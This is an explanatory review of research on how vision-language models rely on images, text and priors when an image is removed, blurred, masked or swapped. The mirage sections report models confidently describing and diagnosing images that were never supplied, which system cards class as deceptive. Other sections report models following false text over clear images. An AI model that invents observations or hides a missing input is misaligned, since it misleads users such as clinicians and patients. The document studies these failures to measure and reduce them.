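# How vision-language models weigh images against textual reasoning when the image is removed or degraded

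## What does a vision-language model receive, and how is the image taken away?

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder. People use these models to caption photographs, read numbers from charts and documents, and answer questions about medical scans. The input has two parts, an image and some text, and a correct answer does not show which part produced it. Suppose a doctor submits a chest X-ray, asks whether there is fluid around the lungs, and gets the answer "yes". That answer may come from the scan, from a note pasted into the prompt, or from a tendency to answer "yes" to questions of that form.

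Researchers try to tell these cases apart by deleting the image, painting over it, blurring it, or swapping it for another patient's, and then checking how the answer changes. The remaining text matters because models tend to rely on it more once the image is gone. "Without the image" can refer to several quite different inputs, and what an experiment can show depends on which one the model received.

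### From pixels to a single sequence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. An image must also be converted into vectors before a language model can use it. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them.

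The encoder is usually a vision transformer. It cuts the image into small square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. Self-attention layers then add information from the other patches to each vector, so the vector for one corner of an X-ray also contains some information about the rest of the image.

These vectors do not yet fit the language model, and a projector converts them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper that introduced the LLaVA model, used a single trained matrix for this. If Z is the encoder's output and W is the matrix, then

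H = W · Z

gives vectors with as many entries as the language model's own word vectors. These are the visual tokens. They go into the prompt beside the tokens of the question, and the language model processes the whole row, generating the answer one token at a time:

p(answer | image, text) = ∏ p(xᵢ | H, text, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token of the answer. Nothing in this formula reserves a share of the answer for H. Visual tokens and word tokens pass through the same layers, and whatever balance exists between them comes from training.

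The *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2025) describes MedGemma, a medical model that recurs in the experiments, as an adaptation of the general-purpose model Gemma 3 with an image encoder tuned on medical pictures. Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring ones until 256 visual tokens remain (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026), while a short question adds perhaps a dozen text tokens. The encoder resizes its input to the same fixed square (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025), so a plain grey image also yields 256 visual tokens. LLaVA-Med, the other medical model that appears often, follows the LLaVA design, with a projector between an image encoder and the language model Mistral-7B.

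Some models work differently. Flamingo, which Liu and colleagues mention, uses cross-attention. The image vectors stay outside the word sequence, and extra layers in the language model take input from them. Other models have no separate encoder, and a light embedding layer feeds pixel patches to the language model. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) studies these models, which include Gemma 4 12B.

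### Three things an answer can rest on

The first candidate is the image, and the second is supplied reasoning, meaning reasoning or findings that someone else has placed in the input as text. Examples include a radiologist's note and an edited copy of the model's own earlier reasoning. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) let a model write out its chain of thought (the reasoning that precedes its answer), then they change one clinical detail in it and feed the altered version back.

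The third candidate is the prior, the answer a model leans towards from the question alone, with neither image nor supplied reasoning. Priors come from regularities in the training data. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phrasing that is almost always followed by "yes" in chest X-ray datasets. A model can learn that association without locating the finding in a scan. A prior is not necessarily a defect, since doctors also know which conditions are common, but it becomes a problem when an answer based on it is mistaken for a reading of the image.

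These candidates are hard to separate on a closed question, which has a small fixed set of answers. If the only answers are "yes" and "no", at least two of the three candidates must lead to the same answer, so an experimenter has to arrange for the third to lead to the other.

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, at the base of the left lung, and a model is asked, "Is there a pleural effusion?" The image supports Yes. Given only the question, without the image or any other text, the model also answers Yes, so that is its prior. Now the prompt includes the image, the question and a sentence of reasoning that supports No: "The lung bases are clear and there is no fluid." If the model answers No, the text has outweighed both the image and the prior. If it answers Yes, the image, the prior, or both may be responsible, and separating them requires changing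 the image.

### Removing, weakening and replacing the image

Image ablation removes all the information in an image, and there are two ways to do it. The first is omission, in which the experimenter leaves the image out of the prompt. The prompt is then shorter because it has no visual tokens, and the language model receives only text. The question still refers to an image, and this mismatch is a potential cue, since a model could respond by pointing out that the image is missing.

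The second way is to replace the image with a blank canvas, a uniform grey, black or white image of the same size. The encoder processes it like any other picture, so the model receives the usual number of visual tokens in the usual positions. Bhowal and Mahanta use a grey canvas because it removes the visual information without changing the prompt's structure or length. However, the canvas's tokens still encode a flat grey field, and Ge and colleagues point out that no model has seen such an image in training. Colour may matter too. On an X-ray, air appears black and bone appears white, so neither colour is obviously neutral. Zafar and colleagues set their grey to the average value of each colour channel.

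Omitting the image and replacing it with a blank canvas can have very different effects on the same model. When *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) compared the two methods on road scenes, one small model kept most of its decisions when given a grey rectangle but changed most of them when given no image. Labels in the literature do not always show which method was used. For example, the "text-only" mode that Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) describe in *PSF-Med* gives the model a uniform grey image.

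Image degradation weakens the information without removing all of it. The visual tokens stay in place, and their content becomes less reliable. Blur destroys fine detail first and spares large shapes, so an enlarged heart may survive a blur that hides a hairline fracture. Noise can come in measured doses. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, mix the original image I with random noise ε:

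Ĩ = (1 − α) · I + α · ε

At α = 0 the image is intact, and at α = 1 only noise remains. They label this condition "blur" even though it adds noise, which is another reason to check what an experiment did to the image. Raising α in steps shows how much noise it takes to change an answer, which a test with a single blank image can't show. In a related technique, Zafar and colleagues cut the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and shuffle them at random, which preserves local texture but destroys the anatomical layout.

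Masking covers one region of the image to test whether an answer depends on the evidence there. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) black out the area that a radiologist marked as showing the finding. Because a black rectangle is unusual on an X-ray and could affect the answer by itself, they also place one of equal size elsewhere as a control. Even a well-placed mask can miss evidence outside its borders. It also matters whether the mask is applied before or after the encoder. Lan and colleagues delete visual tokens in one experiment, but note that the encoder may already have mixed information from the deleted patches into the remaining ones.

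A swap replaces the image with another real one, typically another patient's. The prompt looks normal and the model receives a full set of informative visual tokens, but they are false evidence about the original patient. Lotfinia and colleagues use two versions. In an opposite-label swap, one patient has the finding and the other doesn't, so an answer that depends on the finding should change. In a same-label swap, both patients have the finding or both lack it, so the answer should stay the same. Both versions are needed because two patients' X-rays differ in much besides the finding, including body shape, implanted devices and positioning.

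The invented effusion question shows how much the reading of an answer depends on the intervention. The prior is Yes throughout.

| Image | Supplied reasoning | "Yes" points to | "No" points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with fluid | "No fluid" | Image or prior | Supplied reasoning |
| Omitted | "No fluid" | Prior | Supplied reasoning |
| Grey, black or white canvas | "No fluid" | Prior | Supplied reasoning, or the canvas taken for a clear scan |
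| Heavy blur or noise | "No fluid" | Prior, or surviving traces of fluid | Supplied reasoning, or fluid no longer visible |
| Mask over the left lung base | None | Prior, or signs outside the mask | Image: the covered area had supported Yes |
| Equal mask elsewhere | None | Image or prior | Disturbance from the mask itself |
| Another patient, with fluid | None | Image or prior | Some other difference between the scans |
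| Another patient, no fluid | None | Prior | Image |
| Another patient, no fluid | "There is fluid" | Prior or supplied reasoning | Image |

The strongest evidence comes from comparing pairs of rows. Suppose the model answers Yes with the original X-ray and No with the image omitted, while the sentence "no fluid" stays in the prompt both times. The prior and the text are the same in both runs, so the image must have been counteracting the text. If a grey canvas replaces the image, the same inference needs another run without the sentence. If the model still answers No, the canvas alone could explain the answer.

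Real experiments repeat such comparisons over hundreds of questions, since any one answer may be a misreading. They must also handle replies that are neither Yes nor No. A model that declines to answer because it has no image has arguably done the right thing, and Lotfinia and colleagues exclude such replies from their rates and count them separately.

### Flip rate, image gap and grounding

The flip rate is the share of items on which an intervention changes the answer from a stated baseline. For N items, with bᵢ the baseline answer to item i and yᵢ the answer after the intervention,

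flip rate = (number of items with yᵢ ≠ bᵢ) / N

Bhowal and Mahanta measure the effect of an edited chain of thought by comparing the model's answer with the one it gives when it receives its own unedited chain, not with the one it gives from the image alone. Because adding any text can change an answer, this baseline separates the effect of the edit from the effect of adding text. The term also has another common meaning. Sadanandan and Behzadan use it for the share of questions on which rewording alone changes the answer, with the image unchanged.

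The image gap is accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the image absent or blank. Zafar and colleagues compute it with a grey canvas and call it "Blank Drop". It is easy to calculate but also easy to over-interpret, because gains and losses cancel. If a model gets 70 of 100 yes/no questions right with the images and 60 right without them, the image gap is 10 points. The flip rate, the share of answers that change when the image is removed or blanked, could be as low as 10%, if ten right answers became wrong and nothing else changed. It could also be 70%, if 40 right answers became wrong and all 30 wrong ones became right. The gap also depends on the mix of questions. A model that answers No to every blank canvas will score whatever share of the questions has No as the correct answer, and that score is little evidence of how it handles a real scan.

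Grounding is the dependence of an answer on what the image shows, as tested by changing the image. (In computer vision, the word can also mean matching a phrase to a region of a picture.) It is separate from correctness, since a model can guess Yes correctly from its prior without using the image, or use the image but mistake a shadow for fluid. A changed answer isn't always a sign of grounding either, because a model could react to any new picture at random. To account for this, Lotfinia and colleagues take the share of correct answers that change when the image is swapped for one with the opposite label, and subtract the share that change when it is swapped for one with the same label. A model that always answers Yes scores zero on this measure, whatever its accuracy.

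Text reliance is how closely the answer follows the text in the input. It is measured separately from grounding, by changing the text and observing how the answer changes. Low grounding does not establish high text reliance, because the answer may come from the model's prior instead.

### VQA-RAD

Several of the medical experiments take their questions from VQA-RAD, which Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*. It contains 315 images from an open teaching archive, each from a different patient: 107 chest X-rays, 104 CT or MRI slices of the head and 104 CT slices of the abdomen. Fifteen clinical trainees wrote the questions, phrasing them as they would to a colleague. They were told to write questions that could be answered from the image alone and had only one correct answer, although they also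 had captions that gave some of the findings.

The full set has 3,515 questions, of which 1,515 are free-form, 733 are rewordings, and 1,267 fit the original questions into templates. The public file has 2,248 entries, the total of the first two groups, which is why papers give different sizes for the same dataset. Among the free-form questions, 58% are closed, and most of those take yes or no, with 405 answers of "yes" and 406 of "no". A model that always gives the same answer would therefore get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. Although the answers are balanced overall, a particular phrasing may go with one answer more often. The "closed" label also covers some questions with named options, such as which type of MRI scan an image is. Bhowal and Mahanta base their main results on closed questions, which are the least ambiguous to score.

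Some images appear in both the official training and test sets of VQA-RAD, so the *MedGemma Technical Report* uses a different split. The report also lists 1,391 VQA-RAD question-and-answer pairs among MedGemma's training data. When MedGemma answers a VQA-RAD question correctly without the image, it may therefore be relying partly on memory of that question.

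## What does a model say when the image is missing?

When vision-language models are asked "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image and no supplied reasoning, they often answer as if they had the X-ray, whereas a radiologist would ask for it.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "mirage" for a model's confident description of an image that nobody provided. The model does not mention that the image is missing, express doubt or present its description as hypothetical. The paper distinguishes this from a hallucination, which adds a false detail to a real input, such as a dog that is not in the photograph. A mirage invents the input itself, though the resulting answer may still happen to be correct.

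### Mirage rates on Phantom-0

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that do not exist, to find out how often this happens. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and skin lesions to bird species, circuit diagrams and licence plates. They sent the questions as plain text through the APIs of commercial models, with no other instructions. They added "Answer based on the image." to the few questions that could pass for general knowledge, such as one about the phase of the moon.

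GPT-5 then judged every reply, and the mirage rate is the share it did not flag for mentioning a missing image or expressing uncertainty. The tested models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of these, and their mirage rates averaged more than 60% across the categories. Newer versions of a model sometimes had higher rates than older ones.

Some replies were very specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and reported ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked what type of tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with anatomical details that fit its answer.

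The judge's instructions don't exactly match the definition of a mirage. GPT-5 had to check whether a reply admitted that the image was missing or expressed doubt, but not whether it described an image. A one-word reply of "kidney" therefore counts as a mirage, while a long invented description containing the word "probably" may not, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the reported one.

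Mirages became more common when Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with the kind of prompt that evaluators often use, which told the model to "base your statements on the visual evidence in the data". Most models then had mirage rates of 90–100%. This instruction could lead a model to notice that the image is missing, but it also implies that there is one.

A similar effect appeared in the companies' chat applications. Models noticed the missing image more often there than through the programming interfaces, but when the researchers added the line "Number of attachments: 1", mirage rates rose to similar levels. The models relied on a false statement in the text about the input. Software that sends images to a model often adds such lines automatically, so a failed upload could produce a normal-looking report with no warning.

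### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues tested whether the invented patients in mirages about medical images tend to be healthy or ill. They asked one model, Gemini-3-Pro, to describe an image and give a final diagnosis. Their prompts covered five kinds of image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They ran each prompt 200 times, changing only the random seed, which affects the model's choice among likely words.

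The most frequent single results included "normal" and replies with no diagnosis, a category that covered refusals, empty replies and admissions that there was no image. But diseases, taken together, outnumbered both. Common diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

The prompt probably encouraged this, since it mentioned one attachment, called the image "my" scan, and requested a diagnosis, which suggests that there is something to diagnose. Melanoma is also the obvious worry when someone asks about a mole. Whether the results are biased depends on the comparison. They are far more alarming than a random sample of the population would be, but they may be close to the mix of diseases in the images that people post online or collect for teaching. The experiment included no real scans for comparison.

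Not all medical mirages describe disease. On Phantom-0, GPT-5 answered a question about a chest X-ray with a formal report of no acute abnormality. False reassurance like this could do as much harm as a false alarm, and is less likely to prompt anyone to check whether the image uploaded.

### Assuming an image and declaring a guess

A model that produces a mirage may just be guessing and presenting the guess as an observation. If so, telling it that the image is missing should change its wording but leave its accuracy about the same. Asadi and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.1 three sets of multiple-choice questions without the images: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (30 university subjects). In the first condition, GPT-5.1 got the usual prompt, which for MicroVQA tells the model to answer "based on the microscopy image". In the second, the prompt also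 explained that the image had been removed, and asked the model to make its best guess and write down its reason.

Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three sets. On MMMU-Pro, the first prompt did better in 23 subjects and the second in five, with two ties. If the prompts were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The wording clearly affected accuracy, but the reason is disputed.

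Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes of answering. In one, it treats its answer as a guess and reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question. In the other, it answers as if there were an image, constructing a plausible scene using subtler patterns learned in training. This would explain why its invented descriptions tend to fit the answer it chooses.

There are simpler explanations, because the second prompt changed several things at once. It said the image was missing, invited a guess, and asked for a written reason. The invitation to guess might lead a model to reason less about the problem. The new sentences also contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to use the image. Memory could play a part too, because these question sets are public, and a model trained on them may recall an answer more easily when the prompt has its usual form.

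Another of their own results supports this kind of explanation. Gemini-3-Pro, also working without images, became more accurate when the prompt named the question set. Small changes in wording can therefore alter accuracy without changing whether the model assumes there is an image.

A better test would use four prompts. Two would state that the image is missing and two would not, and one prompt in each pair would also ask for a guess and a reason. If accuracy fell whenever the prompt stated that the image was missing, with or without that request, the case for two modes would be stronger. The evidence would still be indirect, because accuracy alone can't show what happens inside the network. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference.

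People who build image benchmarks often ask a model to guess without the image, then discard the questions it gets right. Under either explanation, this method would miss some questions that GPT-5.1 can answer without the image.

### Missing, blurred and low-resolution X-rays

These experiments used general-purpose models. A model with specialist training might notice that it has no scan. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this on chest X-rays. Its dataset, also called CheXthought, records 501 radiologists and trainees reasoning aloud while tracing with a cursor the areas they were looking at. The researchers used it to train two versions of the general model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. CheXthought-CoT learned from the reasoning alone, and CheXthought-VLM learned from the cursor traces as well. They compared both with the original Qwen model and MedGemma 1.5.

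In the first test, each model received the prompt "Interpret this CXR [chest X-ray] and provide step-by-step diagnostic reasoning" with no image attached. The second test used blurred or reduced-resolution X-rays to check whether the model recognised that poor image quality limited its interpretation.

| Model | Reported findings with no image | Recognised blur | Recognised low resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
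| CheXthought-VLM | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| CheXthought-CoT | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 100% | 20% | 12% |

The first column is less conclusive than it looks because it comes from a single prompt. Without an image, every trial has the same input, so repeating the trial reveals little about how the models would respond to other wordings. The prompt also presupposes an X-ray, as did the instructions that raised the rates on Phantom-0. Still, the result shows that training on expert reasoning about real scans did not teach the two CheXthought models to notice when there was no scan.

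A model that invents findings when the X-ray is missing can still depend on the X-ray when it has one. When Sharma and colleagues blacked out the region that showed a disease, CheXthought-VLM continued to report the disease in only 4% of cases.

Three of the four models recognised every blurred X-ray, but none reliably noticed when the X-ray was missing. This is possibly because the visual tokens of a blurred X-ray can show that the picture is poor, while the only clue to a missing X-ray is that the question refers to an image that isn't in the input. Little in ordinary training requires a model to check for that mismatch.

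The image-quality figures don't include how often the models complained about intact X-rays, so a model that complained about every image would also score 100%. Indiscriminate complaints can't explain the whole pattern, because CheXthought-CoT and the original Qwen model recognised blur far more often than low resolution. MedGemma 1.5 usually gave no sign of noticing either, which matters for any experiment that blurs an image and assumes the model will treat it as weaker evidence.

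### Why ordinary training allows mirages

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026), Ahmed, Miah and colleagues attribute mirages to how these models learn. One part of their explanation concerns models that ignore images, and the other concerns what a model does when there is no image.

Let Q be a question, V its image and A the correct answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss, −log p(A | Q, V), which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The lowest average that any model can reach is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once both the question and the image are known. A model that ignores the image can get no lower than H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains given the question alone. The difference is

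H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides. When it is small, a model that ignores every image has almost the same training loss as the best possible model.

Suppose every yes-or-no question in a training set can be answered from its image. If "yes" and "no" are equally common for a given wording, ignoring the image adds one bit of loss per question. If "yes" is correct 95% of the time for that wording, ignoring the image adds only about 0.29 bits. Training then rewards the model much less for learning to read the image, even though a person could still answer every question by looking at it.

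This compares the lowest losses that two kinds of model can reach, and it does not show that training will produce the kind that ignores images. Any difference above zero still favours the model that uses them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that training nonetheless pushes models towards ignoring images, because the language model is already highly trained when the image encoder is added. It can reduce the loss quickly by exploiting the text, which leaves little error for the visual components to learn from. This is a hypothesis, and the strength of any such effect must vary by subject, since having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points across the ten domains they studied.

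The first part explains why a model might neglect an image, but not why a model that uses every real image well can still produce mirages, as CheXthought-VLM does. The second part of the explanation covers this case. Ordinary training examples all come with the right image, so the training loss does not depend on what the model does when the image is absent, and no example rewards the model for saying that it cannot answer.

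Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills the gap with the images that its training data make likely for the question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) · p̂(v | q) dv

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability that the model implicitly assigns to image v given question q. The formula averages the answers the model would give for each possible image, weighted by the probability of that image. If one kind of image dominates, the result is close to an answer about that kind of image. Statisticians use the term imputation for replacing a missing value with a likely one. Imputation would explain the serious diagnoses from Gemini-3-Pro, since medical images tend to enter datasets because they show something noteworthy.

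Ahmed and colleagues present the averaging as an assumption, and it is hard to test from answers alone. If p̂ matches how often each image actually accompanies the question, the integral equals p(a | q), the prior. A model that fills in an image would then give the same answers as one that goes straight from the question to the most likely words. The range of diagnoses in the 200 runs of Gemini-3-Pro, though, fits an average over many images more easily than it fits a single most likely image.

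There is more direct evidence for the claim about training. Ahmed and colleagues took Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replaced the images with black canvases, and found mirages in 72% of its replies. They then trained it further on ordinary examples, each with its correct image, and the rate rose to 100%. Further training had removed what tendency the model had to object. (When the examples also included black canvases, with a refusal as the target, the rate fell to zero.)

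Part of that rise may come from a change in answering style, since a model that has learned to reply in a word or two has little room to object to the question. In a separate test on a mixture of black canvases and wrong images, merely instructing the original model to answer directly doubled the rate from 45% to 90%.

Without such an instruction, mirage rates on this mixture of inputs ranged from 45% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 88% for Idefics3-8B among the ten open models tested. Larger Qwen2.5-VL models had lower rates, 39% at 32 billion parameters and 28% at 72 billion. All of these rates are probably too high because the automated judge overcounted mirages. People who checked a sample of replies agreed with about 60% of its positive verdicts.

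### Developers' own tests

At least one model has now been trained to handle missing images. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes training gpt-5-thinking on tasks it could not complete. Some were requests with essential content removed, such as a question about an image that was not available. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting the problem.

OpenAI then tested the model on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the images removed. It classed 9% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 87% for its earlier model o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement may not all come from this training. The test also closely resembles the training tasks, so a low rate on charts may not carry over to X-rays or licence plates. GPT-5 was among the models whose mirage rates averaged above 60% on Phantom-0,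 which has a wider range of questions and a different scoring rule.

The improvement did not last through the next versions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) compared GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking on CharXiv without images. When the prompt set strict output requirements, such as a single integer, the deception rate was 34.3% for GPT-5.1 and 88.8% for GPT-5.2. With looser requirements, the rates were 34.1% and 54%.

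OpenAI attributes the increase partly to GPT-5.2 prioritizing the required format over abstaining. The figures support this partial explanation, since loosening the format lowered GPT-5.2's rate by about 35 points but left it 20 points above GPT-5.1's, which barely changed. The result also matters for experiments with closed questions, where a model might have pointed out the missing image if the prompt had allowed it.

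Evidence on the models of late 2026 is thinner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two tests in its section on deceiving users, one on coding tasks and one in which the model needs a search tool that is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of "input hallucinations". According to the online summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, these include content that the model invents when inputs are missing, and the inputs are not limited to images.

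When a model gets better at handling broken tools, that is weak evidence that it has also gotten better at handling missing images. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the deception rate with broken browsing tools fell only slightly, from 9.4% to 9.1%, while the rate with missing images rose sharply. A broken tool typically returns an error message that the model can read, but an image that fails to upload may leave no trace in the input.

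## How far do models follow supplied text when the image is clear?

To find out whether removing the image makes a model rely more on text, researchers need to know how much it relies on text when the image is clear. They measure this by pairing a clear image with a false statement and checking which of the two the model's answer matches.

### False passages beside intact pictures

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, named this tendency "blind faith in text". They collected 5,500 questions about everyday photographs (from the VQAv2 dataset), scanned documents, mathematical figures and screenshots of phishing websites. They paired each question with a matching passage that supports the right answer, a corrupted passage that supports a wrong one, and an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. In one example, the question is which green vegetable is on a pizza, and the photograph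 shows green pepper. The matching passage mentions pepper slices, the corrupted passage mentions broccoli florets, and the irrelevant passage describes the education of a Kentucky politician.

Ten models answered from the image alone, from the text alone, and from both together. The text preference ratio (TPR) uses only the questions on which the image-only and text-only answers differ. If p_txt is the share of these on which the combined answer equals the text-only answer, and p_img is the share on which it equals the image-only answer, then

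TPR = p_txt / (p_txt + p_img)

A sentence before each passage warned the model that the text might contain errors. These are some of the results on VQAv2, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy, image alone | Accuracy, corrupted text added | TPR, matching text | TPR, corrupted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 79.1 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 89.2 | 52.4 |
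| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 13.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 49.9 | 9.6 |

The best model would have a high ratio with matching text and a low one with corrupted text. When the passage matches the image, the text-only and image-only answers differ mostly because the model has misread the image, so following the text usually fixes a mistake. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed matching and corrupted passages equally often. Claude Sonnet followed corrupted passages much less often than matching ones, which suggests that it was checking them against the image, although some corrupted passages may also have been implausible even without it.

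The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source. This is probably part of why corrupted text lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by 35 points even though its ratio was only 29%.

The results also depended on the task. Claude Sonnet's ratio under corrupted text was 3% on scanned documents and 29% on questions about mathematical figures, which it answered much less accurately from the image. For the phishing screenshots, Deng and colleagues inserted an invented brand name into the page's text. The accuracy of Molmo-7B-D, an open model, fell from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o's did not fall.

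Irrelevant passages had little effect on answers to VQAv2 questions, with ratios of 4.7% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 1.4% for Claude Sonnet. But when Deng and colleagues used a search algorithm to find passages that resembled the question and had nothing to do with the image, the ratios rose as the resemblance increased.

They also looked at three other factors:

- Instructions made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B's average ratio was 16.8% when the prompt told it to focus on the text and 14.2% when the prompt told it to focus on the image.
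- Larger language models did somewhat better. Between the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-NeXT, the ratio under corrupted text fell by 18 points, but the largest version still followed the text in about two-thirds of the conflicts.
- Order mattered in Phi-3.5, the one model they tested for it. Putting the text before the image raised the ratio for all three kinds of passage.

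### Is an excess of plain text in training to blame?

Deng and colleagues argue that the preference for text may come from an imbalance in training, which uses far more plain text than images. Suppose the training data contain N plain-text examples and M examples that combine text with images. Their theorem puts an upper limit on the model's expected loss for each kind of data. Both limits include a term for how much the two kinds of data differ:

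plain text: M/(N + M) · ε

text with images: N/(N + M) · ε

Here ε is the largest difference between the two expected losses over all settings of the model's parameters. If 99% of the examples are plain text, the term is 0.01ε for plain text and 0.99ε for text with images, so the guarantee is much weaker for text with images.

A weaker guarantee does not mean that the actual loss is higher. Even a higher loss would not by itself imply blind faith in text, because the theorem compares performance on two kinds of example, while blind faith concerns how a model weighs two sources within one example. A model could be worse at image questions overall without following the caption whenever it contradicts the picture.

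The imbalance also does not easily explain why the ten models' ratios under corrupted text ranged from under 10% to over 85%, since all of them presumably learned from far more plain text than images. Other parts of training must matter too, and Deng and colleagues sharply reduced the effect by fine-tuning on a small set of examples that included conflicts.

### Do newer models still follow false text?

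The models in that study date from 2024. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested ten models on chest X-rays, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each of 240 cases, a radiologist confirmed the finding on the X-ray and chose a plausible wrong one. Each model had to pick the finding from 12 options, first from the X-ray alone and then with extra material that pointed to that wrong finding.

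They measured how often a correct image-only answer became wrong. This is a flip rate restricted to items that the model initially got right. They also checked how many of the new answers were the specific finding that the extra material suggested. The averages across the ten models were:

| Misleading material | Correct answers that became wrong | Of these, share that matched the suggested finding |
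|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note on the current X-ray | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Report on an earlier X-ray | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Reason for ordering the scan | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier X-ray from another patient | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow pointing to the wrong place | 61.7% | 16.5% |

False text moved answers towards a particular finding, whereas misleading images mostly scattered them. A false preliminary note also lowered the accuracy of the newest models, from 30.4% to 10.8% for GPT-5.5, from 28.3% to 10.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 21.2% to 11.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. In all three, at least 84% of the overturned answers switched to the finding named in the note.

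However, these accuracies were low even before the note appeared. Random guessing among 12 options would score about 8%, and the best of the ten models reached only 36% from the X-ray alone, so the models struggled to read images that were clear to a radiologist. Some of their correct answers were therefore lucky guesses, and a model can reasonably drop a guess in favour of an explicit note. Weak image reading could also explain part of the contrast between text and images, since a model that can't identify the disease in the current X-ray is unlikely to pick up a false suggestion from an earlier one.

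In a pilot test, fewer answers changed when the prompt drew GPT-5.5's attention to possible conflicts. The results show that recent models can still follow false text about images they read poorly, but not whether the same models would do so when the image is clear, for example by calling the pepper on a pizza broccoli.

### When the text may state the answer

The most dramatic figures come from Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*. They took 1,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a public archive of chest X-rays and their radiology reports. Half were normal and half had exactly one of five conditions, such as pleural effusion or an enlarged heart. Eight models had to say whether each case was abnormal, and the researchers created conflicts by swapping in an image or text from a patient with the opposite label. GPT-5's results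 were:

| Input | Label used for scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matching image and text | Shared label | 0.83 |
| Original image, opposing text | Image's label | 0.18 |
| Opposing image, original text | Text's label | 0.82 |
| Text only | Text's label | 0.83 |
| Image only | Image's label | 0.67 |

GPT-5's score fell sharply when the text was changed and hardly moved when the image was changed, because the model mostly followed the text in both conditions. The two conditions measure the same thing, since in each the model is given an image and a text with opposite labels, and only the scoring differs. A score of 0.18 against the image's label means that the answer matched the text 82% of the time, which is also the score in the other condition. The paired scores of the other models for which Restrepo and colleagues discuss both conditions also add up to about 1. MedGemma's, for example,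 were 0.28 and 0.72.

GPT-5 followed the text in about four out of five conflicts. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on what the text contained. The paper calls it a report of the radiological findings in one passage and the clinical indication or history in another. A history might mention only shortness of breath, while a report might state that there is fluid around the left lung. An earlier study by the same group, *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), used the radiology reports from this archive and noted that some of the medical records it used were inconclusive.

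A related problem is that the labels come from CheXpert, a program that extracts findings from the wording of radiology reports. If the models received those reports, they could score well by extracting the same findings from the text. The labels can also be wrong about the image. In the study by Lee and colleagues, a radiologist who reviewed X-rays from the same archive overrode the CheXpert label in 26 of 240 cases.

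GPT-5's text-only score of 0.83 does not show what kind of text the model was given. The score seems high if the text was a line about symptoms and low if it was a full report that states the finding, so the texts may have varied in how much of the answer they revealed.

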